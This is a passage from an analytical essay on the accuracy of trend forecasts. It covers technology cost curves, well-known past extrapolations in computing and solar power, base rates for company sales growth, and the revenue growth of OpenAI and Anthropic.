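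The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as it should have been. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to correlated shocks, where a good year tends to follow a good year:

$$y_t-y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

Each shock $v$ now affects two years' changes, at full strength in the first and at strength $\theta$ in the second. Over a long period it therefore counts $1+\theta$ times, while the variance of a single year's change rises only by a factor of $1+\theta^2$. For long records and long forecasts, the variance of the error grows by a factor of roughly

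$$\frac{(1+\theta)^2}{1+\theta^2}$$

as Lafond and colleagues show in their later study of experience curves. A $\theta$ of 0.63 fits the observed errors and makes this factor 1.9. With it, the rescaled errors from all the technologies and horizons collapsed closely onto the predicted curve, and the remaining differences were within what the simulations produced by chance.

Farmer and Lafond chose $\theta$ to match the size of the errors, so a match in overall size proves little. The fit of a single $\theta$ across 20 different horizons is stronger evidence. The errors also shrank about as predicted when Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, which suggests that drifts are fairly stable and that a forecaster should use the longest record available.

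The value of $\theta$ is the weakest part of this method. Averaging the correlations measured in the individual records gives only 0.25, which is clearly inconsistent with the distribution of errors. This may be only because short records give poor estimates of correlation. But the higher value that fits the errors may also be compensating for other problems, such as drifts that change over time, and Farmer and Lafond leave open whether their model is correctly specified. Lafond and colleagues later used 0.19 for Wright's law, although matching the errors gave about 0.4. The value that reproduces real errors seems safer for judging how wrong a forecast may be.

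The table applies this to the worked example. Technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile, and the average relation that Farmer and Lafond found gives a volatility of about 0.26 for a drift of 0.315. The last row of the table uses that value. Volatility in their four hardware records ranges from 0.24 for transistors to 0.38 for DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, so the assumed 0.2 is on the low side.

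| Yearly changes in the record | Volatility | 95% range, uncorrelated shocks | 95% range, $\theta$ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 2.5 to 220 | 1.2 to 450 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 4.0 to 134 | 2.2 to 242 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 5.2 to 104 | 3.1 to 173 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 6.7 to 80 | 4.4 to 124 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 2.4 to 227 | 1.1 to 489 |

The central gain is 23-fold in every row. The correction for correlation is an approximation and is least reliable for the 8-year record. Doubling the record from 15 years to 30 does not make up for the correlation, and even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly would still have a wide range. A longer record helps only if the drift stayed the same throughout. For computing hardware, a 30-year record would include years before price-performance growth slowed in the mid-2000s.

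### Wright's law against Moore's law

If cumulative production contains information about cost that the date does not, forecasts based on Wright's law should have smaller errors than those based on Moore's law in its broad sense.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they removed it from the comparison, which is typical when too many parameters are fitted to short records. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

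In the later test by Lafond and colleagues, which used the random-walk method, the two laws usually erred in the same direction, and Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. Its forecasts also used the production figures that each technology actually reached. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, and the error in that prediction could easily cancel so small an advantage.

Moore's law and Wright's law would give different forecasts if production stopped growing exponentially, and solar power may soon provide a test. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their deployment has to slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity in 2050 will cost about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and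 12 to 15 dollars under Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower deployment. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast, and they still consider the choice of method an open question.

### Models against experts

In the comparisons so far, mostly in energy, experts have not forecast costs more accurately than a formula that uses two numbers, even though they know things that a cost record does not contain, such as which factories are under construction or which design has just failed.

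In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared earlier expert forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws that used only data available at the time. The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary with comments from the researchers.

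Six technologies over ten years or less is a small sample, and because these six shared the same energy policies and markets, they are closer to one or two independent cases. The researchers warn against concluding that models are better in general. But the experts' main fault, giving ranges that are too narrow, is common. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts often find serious overconfidence. For 2030 costs, the experts in the comparison again gave narrower ranges than the models. Expert forecasts can also change a great deal over time. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that in 2020 specialists expected wind costs in 2050 to be half of what a 2015 survey had predicted.

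Experts may do better on questions closer to what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each project needs its own design. They then used past technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast costs would fall. For solar, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% of the actual costs. The approach is promising for technologies too new to have a cost record.

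In the energy comparison, the models, like the experts, forecast too little progress for five of the six technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's longer forecasts, actual progress was instead slightly slower than predicted, though the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years. Past errors therefore give no clear reason to shift a ten-year forecast up or down. They do suggest that forecasts for related technologies tend to err in the same direction, so the errors may not fully cancel when several forecasts are averaged.

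### Technologies that enter the data because they improved

These technologies are not a random sample. Nagy and colleagues included whatever data they could find. Lafond and colleagues took their set from examples in the literature and say it probably has a strong sample bias. People publish cost curves mainly for products whose costs have fallen.

In a second selection, Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, corn and gas pipelines. They judged improvement over each complete record, including years that a forecaster in the past could not have seen. A technology that improved for ten years and then got worse for ten might therefore be dropped, along with some of the worst forecasts anyone could have made about it.

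The remaining 53 are also a lopsided group, with 39 classified as chemicals (including some metals, such as aluminium). Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so those records end just before the 1973 oil shock raised the price of many raw materials. Only five of the 53 improved as fast as today's AI chips: transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing.

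Part of the selection is reasonable, because people extrapolate trends that have already shown improvement, and technologies with such a record are the right comparison. Farmer and Lafond also repeated the analysis with a random half of the technologies removed and got the same pattern of errors. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on a few odd cases, but this test cannot reveal a bias that the whole collection shares. They also argue that cleaner data would improve forecasts, since many of their units changed over time. For example, a television set of 1970 is a different product from one of 1950.

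That argument covers noise but not the missing reversals. Selection probably makes the lower end of the range too optimistic, and nobody has measured by how much. Also, when any trend attracts attention for its speed, some of that speed was probably luck, so the estimated drift is likely to be a little too high.

### Breaks and ceilings

A random walk with constant drift cannot represent a lasting change in the average rate of progress, but such changes happen. *From Sputnik to Starship*, which studies the cost of space launches, found signs that costs began to fall faster with experience from about 2010. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that onshore wind costs recently fell by 35% to 46% with each doubling of experience, two to four times the long-term rate. Forecasts based on the older trends would have been too pessimistic,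 but the recent faster declines may not continue.

Farmer and Lafond reply that their 53 records contain several clear breaks, and that the measured errors include the effects of those breaks. A range calibrated on those errors therefore allows for breaks of ordinary size and frequency. This is a good reason to prefer the $\theta$ of 0.63 to the lower value taken from individual records. The range still doesn't allow for a break larger than any in the data.

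The model also lets costs fall forever. Adding a fitted ceiling on performance, or a floor under cost, can easily make the forecast worse, because early data contain little information about such limits. For this reason, Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024) examined the reliability of several S-curve models in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*. Baumgärtner and Farmer also warn that forecasters in this field have tended to overfit.

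Splitting a cost into its parts can reveal a floor without any curve fitting. Baumgärtner and Farmer did this for wind power. The cost of turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls ever more slowly towards a floor of about 35 dollars per megawatt-hour. A trend fitted to the total would miss this slowdown. For solar power, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year, and the breakdown shows no floor. The breakdown of NVIDIA's thousandfold gain suggests that progress in AI chips could slow in a similar way.

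A ceiling lowers the top of the range but not the bottom. With correlated shocks, the top of the range is a 242-fold gain in performance per dollar. That would exceed even the 200-fold gain in energy efficiency that Ho and colleagues thought was still possible for silicon chips in 2023, and electricity would become a much larger share of the cost of computing.

None of these ranges includes the error from choosing the wrong model or measure. For electrolysers, the devices that split water to make hydrogen, *The structure of technological learning* shows that different reasonable models give clearly different forecasts even with the same learning rate. The problem is far worse for AI software, where different methods imply ten-year gains that differ by much more than any range in the table. The random-walk formula gives a usable estimate of the error for hardware, but at best a minimum for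 software.

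## What became of past long-range extrapolations

Farmer and Lafond applied a fixed formula to cost records, but people who publish forecasts also choose which trend to extend and whether to expect it to speed up or stop. Six well-known forecasts made between 1965 and 2018 show how much those choices can matter.

### Two forecasts of computing progress

Moore's forecast of 65,000 components per chip by 1975 extended a yearly doubling that had lasted about four years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, complexity doubled nine times over the decade instead of ten, which implies about 33,000 components, half the forecast.

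Moore's forecast did well for one based on such a short record. Using the volatility of later transistor prices, the error formula gives a 50% chance of a miss larger than threefold. Moore had also checked that there was room for 65,000 components, which would fit on about a quarter of a square inch at the spacing manufacturers already used. But the result depends on counting the densest chips, which were memories. Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 had only around 5,000 transistors. The Computer History Museum calls Moore's revised rate of 1975 a "self-fulfilling prophecy" that came to drive the industry, so its later success is not independent evidence that trends persist.

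Kurzweil's forecasts of computing per dollar fared worse the further ahead they reached. In a 1999 book he predicted that a $1,000 computer would do a trillion calculations per second in 2009 and 20,000 trillion, his estimate for a human brain, in 2019. By 2001 he had moved the second date to 2023. The 2009 forecast held if graphics cards count, since a $380 card of that year peaked at 2.7 trillion, while ordinary processors managed about a tenth of a trillion. The brain forecast failed even by the revised date. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, which cost $1,599 in 2023 (about $930 in 2001 money), peaks at 83 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic and about 330 trillion in 16-bit, so it falls short of the forecast by a factor of 60 to 240.

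Kurzweil's mistake was to assume that growth would accelerate. Getting from one trillion in 2009 to 20,000 trillion in 2019 would have required a doubling every 8.4 months. If Kurzweil had applied the constant 1.6-year doubling time that Nordhaus estimated in 2001 to his own 2009 figure, he would have predicted about 430 trillion for 2023, which is close for 16-bit arithmetic and five times too high for 32-bit. The software engineer Dan Luu lists the belief that exponential progress must continue among Kurzweil's methods, and grades his predictions on all subjects at 7% accuracy, whereas Kurzweil's own review in 2010 claimed 86%.

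### Clock speeds and disks

The chip industry's joint roadmap of 2001 forecast that leading processors would go from 1.7 billion cycles a second to 11.5 billion in 2010 and nearly 29 billion in 2016. That implied growth of 21% a year, well below the roughly 50% a year at which Intel's clock speeds had risen since 1993. But Intel's fastest desktop chips ran at just under 4 billion cycles a second in 2010 and about 4.4 billion in 2016. Dennard scaling had ended, and faster clocks now meant more heat. Pat Gelsinger of Intel had warned a conference of chip designers in February 2001 that, at the current pace, a processor would produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor by 2005.

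Kryder's law describes growth in the number of bits a magnetic disk stores per square inch, which rose from 2,000 in 1956 to about 100 billion in 2005, or 44% a year. Chang Soo Kim and Mark Kryder, a former technology chief of the disk maker Seagate, forecast in 2009 that growth of 40% a year would put 14 terabytes on a small two-disk drive by 2020, for about $40. In 2020 such drives held 2 terabytes and cost more than $40.

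Physics was again the main obstacle. A disk stores each bit in a patch of magnetic grains, and packing bits more tightly requires smaller grains. If the grains are too small, ordinary heat can flip their magnetism and erase the data. Harder magnetic materials resist this, but a normal recording head is too weak to write on them. Seagate got around this by heating each spot with a laser during writing, but these drives did not sell in volume until the mid-2020s. The market was also shifting. The Computer History Museum's *2015*, a page on fifty years of Moore's law, notes that flash drives became attractive because disks' moving parts kept their speed from improving nearly as fast as their capacity. This shift probably left less money for disk research.

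Engineers had known about the problem with small grains for years, but they misjudged when it would matter. In 1997 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated that conventional recording would stop at about 40 billion bits per square inch. Disks passed that density within about six years, and by 2020 they stored over a trillion. A 1997 forecast that assumed growth would stop at the estimated limit would have been further off than Kryder's.

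### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI thought the trend could last "several more years", because chips for AI were improving and companies could afford many more of them. It didn't predict a value for any particular year, but three more years of the same trend would give about a 1,500-fold increase.

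A post on an online forum, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, compared OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time with the largest known experiments. The compute used in the largest experiment had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. The post concluded that the trend had ended at around the time OpenAI published it. Growth had slowed, but it remained rapid. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Researchers who later estimated compute in the same way as OpenAI put the doubling time for 2012 to 2022 at 5.7 months. Over ten years, a 3.4-month doubling time gives a 42-billion-fold increase, compared with a two-million-fold increase for a 5.7-month doubling time.

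OpenAI's own account of the growth gave reason to doubt that it could continue. Until 2014 most of the large results had used between one and eight GPUs, and over the next two years they used 10 to 100. Much of the increase came from researchers learning to run many chips together and being willing to pay for them. The number of chips can multiply very quickly from such a small base, but spending rises with it. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost "single digit millions of dollars". *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 7 billion dollars for the leading system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, and finds that the hardware cost of leading systems doubled every year. Although that is fast growth in spending, it is far too slow to sustain a 3.4-month doubling in computation.

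### Solar power

Official forecasters of solar power made the opposite mistake and underestimated growth. In 2010 the main scenario of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that the world would have about 180 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024. The world passed that level around the start of 2015 and had about 1,900 gigawatts by the end of 2024. Yearly installations rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to over 450 in 2024, although for years new editions of the IEA's scenario showed them levelling off soon after publication.

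The IEA defends these scenarios as descriptions of the effect of policies that governments have adopted or announced, not as forecasts. That describes the method fairly, but many readers used the numbers as forecasts, and the method assumes that governments will stop adding policies even as solar panels get cheaper. At the end of 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, after a decade of growth at roughly 40% a year. Extending that rate to 2024 gives about 3,600 gigawatts, which is nearly twice the real figure, while the IEA's scenario was too low by a factor of ten.

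| Forecast | Trend used | Predicted | Actual | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components per chip double yearly | 65,000 in 1975 | About 33,000 | Ample room to shrink circuits |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Accelerating growth in computing per dollar | 20,000 trillion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 | 83 to 330 trillion | Growth slowed |
| Chip industry roadmap, 2001 | Clock speed up 21% a year | 29 billion cycles per second in 2016 | 4.4 billion | Heat |
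| Kryder and Kim, 2009 | Disk density up 40% a year | 14 terabytes on two small disks in 2020 | 2 terabytes | Unstable grains, late successor technology |
| OpenAI's trend of 2018, if continued | Training compute doubles every 3.4 months | About 1,500-fold growth by 2021 | Under 2-fold | Cost, and a low starting point |
| IEA, 2010 | Solar growth slows to 15% a year | 180 gigawatts in 2024 | About 1,900 gigawatts | Growth continued at 34% a year |

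### Whether the breaks were visible beforehand

A short record does not explain which trends broke. Moore had about four years of data and OpenAI about six, while Kryder had half a century. A better check is to ask how soon the trend would reach a known limit:

$$\text{years left} = \frac{\ln(\text{limit}/\text{present level})}{\ln(1+g)}$$

where $g$ is the yearly growth rate. OpenAI noted that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, and concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". From 5 million dollars, that limit was 200,000 times the current level. But computation was growing 11.5-fold a year on OpenAI's trend. Even if computing per dollar improved by 40% a year, spending would have to grow about eightfold, and a single training run would use up the world's hardware budget in under six years. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, made this objection two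 months after OpenAI's post.

The same check gives about the right date for the stall in clock speeds. A 2001 Pentium 4 used roughly 75 watts, and an ordinary computer's fan can cope with perhaps twice that. Once voltages stop falling, power rises at least as fast as clock speed. At the roadmap's early growth rate of 24% a year, power would double and reach the fan's limit in a little over three years, and clock speeds did stall around 2004. Solar panels, by contrast, supplied about 0.1% of the world's electricity in 2009. At 40% growth a year, they would have needed some twenty years to supply all of it, so the size of the market gave no reason to expect growth to stop by 2024.

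Growth usually slows well before it reaches a limit, so the formula gives the latest date rather than the likely one. It also requires the right limit. The disk researchers of 1997 had the wrong one because they estimated it for the recording method then in use, although a better way of arranging the bits already existed in laboratories. Kryder's 2009 projection depended on a successor technology that nobody had yet made reliable enough to sell. In both cases, the state of the next technology was better evidence than how close the current one was to its limit. Kurzweil's error would have been the hardest to catch this way, since no physical limit was close, but he had no need to assume acceleration.

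### Larger samples of forecasts

People remember forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong, so famous cases reveal little about how often forecasts succeed. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts by nine attributes and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate than those over longer ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the research programme began with 310 verified forecasts and later expanded to 1,055, taken from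 300 documents.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) is the most detailed study of forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins took 761 assessable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from space technology to population, and determined the outcomes of 435. She counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, which is three years early or late for a ten-year forecast.

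| Horizon | Verified forecasts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% |
| 11 to 20 years | 128 | 33% |
| Over 20 years | 260 | 36% |

These figures show that errors in timing grow roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast. Accuracy seems not to decline with distance, contrary to Fye and colleagues, because the permitted error also grows with the horizon. A thirty-year forecast may be nine years out and still count as a success.

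Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, and expert forecasts 16%. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because each method is represented by very few documents. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from one 1964 report. It predicted, for example, that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although they had had one, the bazooka, since 1942. Half of the successful trend forecasts come from a single NASA document. Without that document, trend forecasts succeeded about 37% of the time, no better than forecasts from formal models.

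Experts scored below the 21% success rate that Mullins estimated for a random guess, although she concludes that every method beat guessing. She tested only whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and a method could pass without being better. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for the grant maker Open Philanthropy, also finds the random-guess comparison unconvincing. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he adds that old forecasts rarely state how confident the forecaster was, and that many are too vague to check. He found no large study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided these problems.

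Success rates also depend heavily on how researchers grade forecasts. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports an average accuracy of 0.76 for forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020, but this score rests on experts' judgments of how accurate each statement was. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed a hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had expected by 2000. Fewer than half arrived on time, compared with about 80% of those in computers and communication. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers did better than most, but could not explain why from their data.

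For a trend that grows by 37% a year, getting the date wrong by three years means getting the value wrong by a factor of 2.6. If trend forecasts of computing hardware matched the 48% success rate in Mullins's sample, about half of ten-year forecasts would fall within that factor. With 15 years of data and correlated shocks, the error formula gives a 50% chance of being within a factor of 2.2. The two estimates suggest errors of similar size, although they come from very different forecasts, many of Mullins's being about the growth of cities.

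## How fast companies grow

Sales records exist for thousands of companies, so a forecaster can count how many grew at a given rate. Statisticians call the result a base rate, meaning how often an outcome has occurred in a comparable group of past cases. Unlike the error formula for technologies, a base rate doesn't require a model of how growth works, but its reliability depends on the choice of group.

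### Ten-year records of large companies

Mauboussin and colleagues compiled 41,645 ten-year company records, with sales in constant 2015 dollars. Each company has a separate record for every starting year, so the records overlap heavily.

| Yearly sales growth over ten years | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0% | 7,041 | 16.9% |
| 0% to 5% | 14,236 | 34.2% |
| 5% to 10% | 11,799 | 28.3% |
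| 10% to 20% | 6,717 | 16.1% |
| 20% to 35% | 1,509 | 3.6% |
| 35% to 45% | 210 | 0.5% |
| Above 45% | 133 | 0.3% |

Mean growth was 5.8% a year, higher than the median of 4.9% because a few companies grew very fast. A company was slightly more likely to shrink over a decade than to grow by 10% to 20% a year. Only 343 records, about one in 120, exceed 35% a year, roughly the rate at which NVIDIA's best chips have improved per dollar. Because the records overlap, those 343 probably come from far fewer companies.

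The ten-year growth figures include only companies that lasted ten years, which creates survivorship bias. About half of all public companies disappear within a decade of listing, mostly because they merge or are acquired. Mauboussin and colleagues call the bias modest, but its size depends on the question. The table needs no adjustment for estimating how fast surviving companies grow, but an estimate of the chance that a particular company will still exist in ten years and be six times as large should count the vanished companies as failures. If half of all companies vanished, the share growing by more than 20% a year would fall from 4.4% to 2.2%. Large companies probably last longer than new listings, so the right figure is likely between the two.

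The collection also misses some of the fastest growth, because a company enters it only after becoming one of the thousand most valuable listed companies in the world. By then its growth has often slowed, so these base rates are a poor guide to how fast start-ups grow.

### Gibrat's law

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a company's percentage growth does not depend on its size. With $S_t$ for sales in year $t$, Gibrat's law is

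$$\ln S_t = \ln S_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where the yearly change $\varepsilon_t$ comes from the same distribution for every company. This is the kind of random walk that Farmer and Lafond used for the cost of technologies. The law is attractive because it explains why company sizes are so unequal. Good years compound, so the spread of $\ln S$ widens every year, and eventually there are a few giants and a great many small firms, even if none of them had any advantage at the start.

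If the law held exactly, a company with 200 million dollars in sales and one with 60 billion would have the same chance of doubling within a decade. The records of Mauboussin and colleagues, sorted by sales at the start of each period, show otherwise:

| Sales at the start | Median yearly growth over ten years | Standard deviation (points) | Grew over 20% a year | Shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $325 million | 9.8% | 12.0 | 18% | 5% |
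| $700 million to $1.25 billion | 5.7% | 7.0 | 3.5% | 13% |
| $2 to 3 billion | 4.5% | 6.0 | 2.2% | 15% |
| $4.5 to 7 billion | 3.7% | 6.0 | 1.5% | 21% |
| $12 to 25 billion | 2.7% | 6.1 | 0.9% | 28% |
| Over $50 billion | 1.1% | 5.8 | Almost none | 41% |

Median growth falls steadily with company size, which is clear evidence against Gibrat's claim that average growth is the same at every size. Most of the 133 records showing growth above 45% a year also come from the smallest companies. But above 2 billion dollars, the spread of growth rates hardly changes with size, as Gibrat's law predicts, so chance seems to affect large companies' growth to a similar degree.

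The top row exaggerates the effect of size, because a company with under 325 million dollars in sales can be among the world's thousand most valuable only if investors already expect it to grow. This bias is weaker further down the table, where the median still falls as sales rise.

### Whether fast growers keep growing fast

If last year's growth had no bearing on this year's, a company would have an even chance each year of growing faster than the median company. It would do so $n$ years running with a probability of $(1/2)^n$. American listed companies between 1951 and 1997 came close to this for profits, but not for sales:

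| Grew faster than the median | Five years running | Ten years running |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Sales | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Operating profit | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Net profit | 3.0% | 0.2% |

Sales growth persists weakly. The 6.3% share of companies with five-year runs of above-median growth matches what we would expect if every company had a 57.5% chance each year instead of 50%. Companies whose sales growth had beaten the median for three years in a row had a 23% chance of beating it for the next three, compared with 12.5% by luck. For net profit the chance was also 12.5%, so past profit growth did not help predict future profit growth. A company can raise its sales by cutting prices or offering easy credit, but both cost money.

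Even these figures probably overstate persistence, because they cover only companies that lasted, while the median those companies had to beat each year includes companies that were about to disappear.

The spread of growth rates in the Base Rate Book also suggests that fast growth tends not to persist. The standard deviation falls from 12.3 percentage points over five years to 8.0 over ten. Averaging over the longer period would hardly reduce it if fast-growing companies kept growing fast, and would divide it by $\sqrt 2$, giving 8.7, if each year's growth were independent.

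Mauboussin and colleagues argue that analysts expect too narrow a range of growth. Analysts' three-year growth forecasts for large companies in 2016 had a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points, compared with 18.7 for actual three-year growth since 1950. This difference doesn't show that analysts are overconfident, because a forecast is an average over possible outcomes. Even a perfectly calibrated analyst's forecasts would vary less than the outcomes, which include luck. Better evidence of overconfidence comes from a survey that asked chief financial officers for ranges they were 80% sure would contain stock market returns. Returns fell within those ranges only a third of the time.

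### Tesla's goal of 50% a year

In 2015 Elon Musk set a goal for Tesla to increase sales by 50% a year for a decade, a 58-fold rise from about 6 billion dollars. Mauboussin and colleagues compared this goal with their base rates. Among companies with sales of 4.5 to 7 billion dollars, none had grown by more than 35% a year over ten years, and only 0.2% had grown by 30% to 35% a year. These rates are adjusted for inflation and Musk's goal presumably was not, but adjusting it lowers it only to about 45%.

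Tesla's revenue in 2025, at the end of the ten years, was about 95 billion dollars, a little over a quarter of the 346 billion that the goal implied. It had risen 16-fold from 6 billion, or by 32% a year (about 28% after inflation). Fewer than one in a hundred companies of that starting size had done as well. Tesla missed the goal, as was likely from the base rate, but a forecaster who relied on the median growth rate of 3.7% a year would have expected sales of under 9 billion in 2015 dollars, far below the actual figure of about 70 billion.

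Tesla grew at about the rate Musk had promised until 2022, but much more slowly over the next three years. Its sales in 2015 turned out to be only about 4 billion dollars, and by 2022 they had reached 81 billion, a rise of 54% a year. Another three years at 50% would have brought them to about 275 billion. Instead they grew by about 5% a year, so the earlier growth was poor evidence about those three years.

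### From 10 billion dollars to 100 billion

OpenAI has set a steeper goal than Tesla's. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025) found seven American companies in fifty years that went from about 10 billion dollars in revenue to 100 billion within ten years. Tesla and Meta took seven years, which means growth of 39% a year, although Tesla's revenue peaked just short of 100 billion. NVIDIA, Apple and Amazon took eight, Walmart nine and Google ten. Outside America, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, took five. At the time, OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow from 13 billion dollars in 2025 to 100 billion in 2028.

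The search relied largely on asking AI models, with manual spot checks, so it may have missed some cases. It also covered only the companies that succeeded and did not count how many started from 10 billion.

*Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) compares OpenAI's sales projections with the past growth of American public companies. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI projected 145 billion dollars in sales for 2029, up from 3.7 billion in 2024, which is growth of 108% a year. The paper has 18,897 five-year growth records from 1950 to 2024 for companies that started with sales of 2 to 5 billion dollars. Their average growth was 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, and none came near 108%. A later projection of 200 billion dollars in 2030 requires growth of 72.7% a year from 2025. None of the nearly 3,700 records starting from 10 to 15 billion dollars reached that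 rate, nor did any of the 16,400 starting from 6.5 billion or more.

Mauboussin and Callahan put the chance of reaching the 2029 goal, on the base rate alone, at less than 0.1%. One of their methods uses the rule that if an event has never happened in $N$ independent trials, its probability is very likely below $3/N$. With $N$ = 18,897 five-year records, that limit is 0.016%. But the records are not independent, because they come from only 2,229 companies and each company's five-year periods overlap. Counting each company once raises the limit to 0.13%. They also describe the goal as 9.5 standard deviations above the mean, which would make it practically impossible if growth followed a normal distribution. They concede that it doesn't, and that about one record in a thousand shows growth of 55% to 60% a year, where a normal distribution would predict almost none.

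Just after their data ended, NVIDIA's revenue rose from 16.7 billion dollars in fiscal 2021 to about 216 billion in fiscal 2026. That is growth of 67% a year, close to the 72.7% that OpenAI needs, and NVIDIA started from slightly higher revenue. This is not independent evidence, though, because NVIDIA's growth came from the same AI boom.

Morgan Stanley's follow-up report, *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (May 2026), grants that base rates change over time and that past results do not make OpenAI's goal unachievable. The factors in OpenAI's favour are rapid adoption, a very high recent growth rate, and the proven ability of businesses built on software and ideas to grow fast. The case against is that disruptive inventions have been common since 1950, so their effects are already in the data. Most of the all-time leaders in sales growth also relied on acquisitions, so base rates that include acquisitions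 overstate the chances of a company growing on its own.

### Run rates and booked revenue

By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had grown faster than their own forecasts. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) gives their combined revenue run rate as $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by that August. The run rate grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and its growth in 2026 was equivalent to 7.5-fold a year.

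A run rate is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. Booked revenue is what a company has recorded over a whole period. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of $G$ each year, the two are related by

$$\frac{\text{revenue booked over the past year}}{\text{run rate at its end}} = \frac{1-1/G}{\ln G}$$

For a company growing by 5% a year, booked revenue is 98% of the run rate. If revenue doubles each year, the share is 72%, and if it grows ninefold, the share is only 40%. Comparing an AI company's run rate with an older company's annual sales therefore overstates the AI company's relative size.

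Anthropic published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public. American rules require auditors to check the annual figures in such a filing, but not the more recent quarterly ones. The booked revenue below comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and, for 2026, from its *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which covers an amended filing made a week later.

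| Period | Anthropic's booked revenue | Run rate at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | – |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | About $1 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | About $9 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $71 billion |

The accounts broadly confirm the earlier press reports. A run rate that grew at a constant percentage rate from 1 billion to 9 billion dollars during 2025 would produce about 3.6 billion in revenue. Anthropic booked 4.6 billion, so the reported run rates were, if anything, too low.

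Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. That is a sharp slowdown, but 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.6-fold a year. The run rate was 81 billion dollars at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). It rose by 14% in that month alone, after rising by only 9% in August and September together, if the reported 65 billion dollars for the end of July is right. Monthly figures are evidently too erratic to show when a slowdown began. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its growth rate could decline, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports.

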